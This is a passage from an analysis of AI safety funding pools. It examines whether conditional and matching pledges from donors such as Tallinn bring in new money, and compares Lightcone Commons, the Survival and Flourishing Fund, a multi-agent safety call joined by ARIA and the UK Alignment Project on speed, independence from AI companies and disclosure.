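| Joined because of the pledge | 4 | 8 |
| Of that, would have gone to other safety work | 3 | 2 |
| **New money for safety because of the pledge** | **1** | **6** |

The first Lightcone round looks more like the left-hand column. Moskovitz and the two funds account for about $9m of the other donors' $14.3m, and nearly all of that would have gone to safety or closely related work anyway. The Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, was closing and had to spend its remaining money somewhere. At most about $5.3m, from the anonymous and smaller donors, could have been new. Habryka knew little about most of these donors' usual giving but guessed that they also focused on AI risk. More of the extra money that arrived after July may have been new, but its sources aren't clear.

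The condition could still have influenced Moskovitz. Without his $5m, the others on the list would have given $9.3m, slightly too little to release Tallinn's $10m. But if the pool had failed, Tallinn could have given that money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund instead. A donor who expected this would know that joining changed who chose the grants but not how much money safety research received.

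A conditional pledge puts more pressure on other donors if the person making it would really spend the money elsewhere. For someone who cares about safety, carrying out that threat would mean giving up work they value. But Tallinn may have had a more practical reason to wait for others to join, since a new platform with only one large donor offers little beyond what he already had.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also used conditional money on a larger scale. In 2025, about $9.7m of its $34.3m was in "matching pledges", which an organisation could collect only by raising money elsewhere. Tallinn might add $1 for each outside dollar, though the rate could be as low as 50 cents or as high as $3. The software scored applicants higher if they accepted such pledges, on the assumption that they would bring in outside money.

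The assumption is doubtful for organisations that already had a large donor. FAR.AI accepted a $719,000 pledge in the same year that Coefficient gave it a $28.7m grant. If Coefficient's grant counted as outside money, FAR.AI could have met the condition without finding a new donor. A commenter on Habryka's post who had used a matching pledge wrote that much of the matching "isn't really counterfactual". Lightcone Commons gives such pledges no special treatment and leaves evaluators to judge what they add.

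Tallinn has also offered at least $5m for a prize to encourage frontier companies to inspect one another's security. He will add $1 for every $2 from other donors, up to $5m more. This prize is more likely to lead to work that wouldn't happen otherwise, since companies have little reason to let rivals inspect them. But the other donors' money will be new to the field only if it doesn't come from their existing safety budgets.

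A donor or government could make its match more likely to attract new money by matching only what partners give above their average for the previous three years. If a company has averaged $4m a year in grants to outside safety researchers and now offers $6m, the funder would match $2m. The company couldn't get a match just by moving an existing grant into the pool, although it might still get one for an increase it had already planned.

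The strongest argument for these pools is that they might bring in people who haven't started giving. Mowshowitz expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Many of them are busy and know little about grantmaking, so they might take years to give the money away or never do so. If a ready-made platform persuades them to start, the share of partners' money that would have gone to safety anyway (q) could be much lower than in the first round.

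### A public agency as a junior partner

In 2026, the British agency ARIA joined a funding call for research on multi-agent safety, the risks that arise when AI systems interact. The other funders were Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Together the funders offered up to $10m, in grants of up to $1m lasting one or two years. Applications closed in early August, and by 1 November the funders had not announced any winners (Manifund).

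Companies have little reason of their own to study failures that arise when their agents interact with someone else's. A shared funding call suits this research because several companies and the public would benefit from the results.

How much ARIA's money adds depends on how the partners arrived at $10m. If the others had already decided what to give and ARIA's contribution came on top, it pays for more projects. If they first set a $10m target and then divided it, each dollar from ARIA saved one of the others a dollar. Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation might spend that dollar on other safety research, but Google might not. The published information doesn't give each partner's share, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

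Being a junior partner costs an agency little, because others supply staff and expertise. But the agency also has less control over how projects are chosen, including whether the selection considers if they would go ahead without the call.

### Comparison with the Alignment Project

None of these pools is clearly better than the government-led one in every respect.

| Pool | Deadline to decisions | Links to AI companies | Topics |
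|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, last round | About 11 months | Four companies contributed, and their association runs it | Biological risks, hacking, AI agents |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | About five months | No company money, but Tallinn owns Anthropic shares | AI safety, policy, biosecurity and more |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Two to three months | Same link through Tallinn | Whatever evaluators and donors choose |
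| Multi-agent safety call | Nearly three months without an announcement | Google DeepMind and Google.org are funders | AI systems interacting |
| UK Alignment Project | About five months | Companies contribute, government runs it | Alignment |

Lightcone Commons decided fastest, and it hopes to hold monthly rounds that take two to three weeks. If applications keep increasing, it may run short of evaluators' time, which is what slowed the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Alignment Project took longer partly because it spent four weeks helping shortlisted teams improve their proposals. Speed may matter most to a team with six months of savings, which can't wait as long as an established university group.

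A fund's independence from AI companies depends partly on its donors' investments. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Shapira was an evaluator for the 2026 round and was encouraging people to apply. Tallinn therefore gains if Anthropic does well, but he also favours legal limits on AI that could reduce its profits. His investment seems to have restricted the grants less than company control might, since evaluators have supported groups that campaign against the industry's plans. A donor who wants more independence from AI companies could give through the Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

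The AI Safety Fund has the closest ties to AI companies. It pays for tests of their models, and their association has managed it since Meridian closed. Its grantees therefore have the same reason to be lenient as any tester a company pays. The Alignment Project reduces this problem by using government assessors, although its partners also have a say in decisions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund discloses the most about its money. For nearly every grant in 2025, it published the amount, recipient, purpose, recommending track and any matching pledge. The Frontier Model Forum named its 11 most recent grantees and their projects but gave only the total amount awarded to them. The Alignment Project has listed the projects it funds but not how much most partners contributed.

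The donors' pools could also produce better evidence about additionality than the government has so far. Their software records which projects evaluators wanted to fund and how much each donor was willing to pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could contact the roughly 80 applicants it considered but didn't fund in 2026 and compare what they did next with those records. With Moskovitz as a donor, it could also ask Coefficient which of its grantees would have received the same money anyway.
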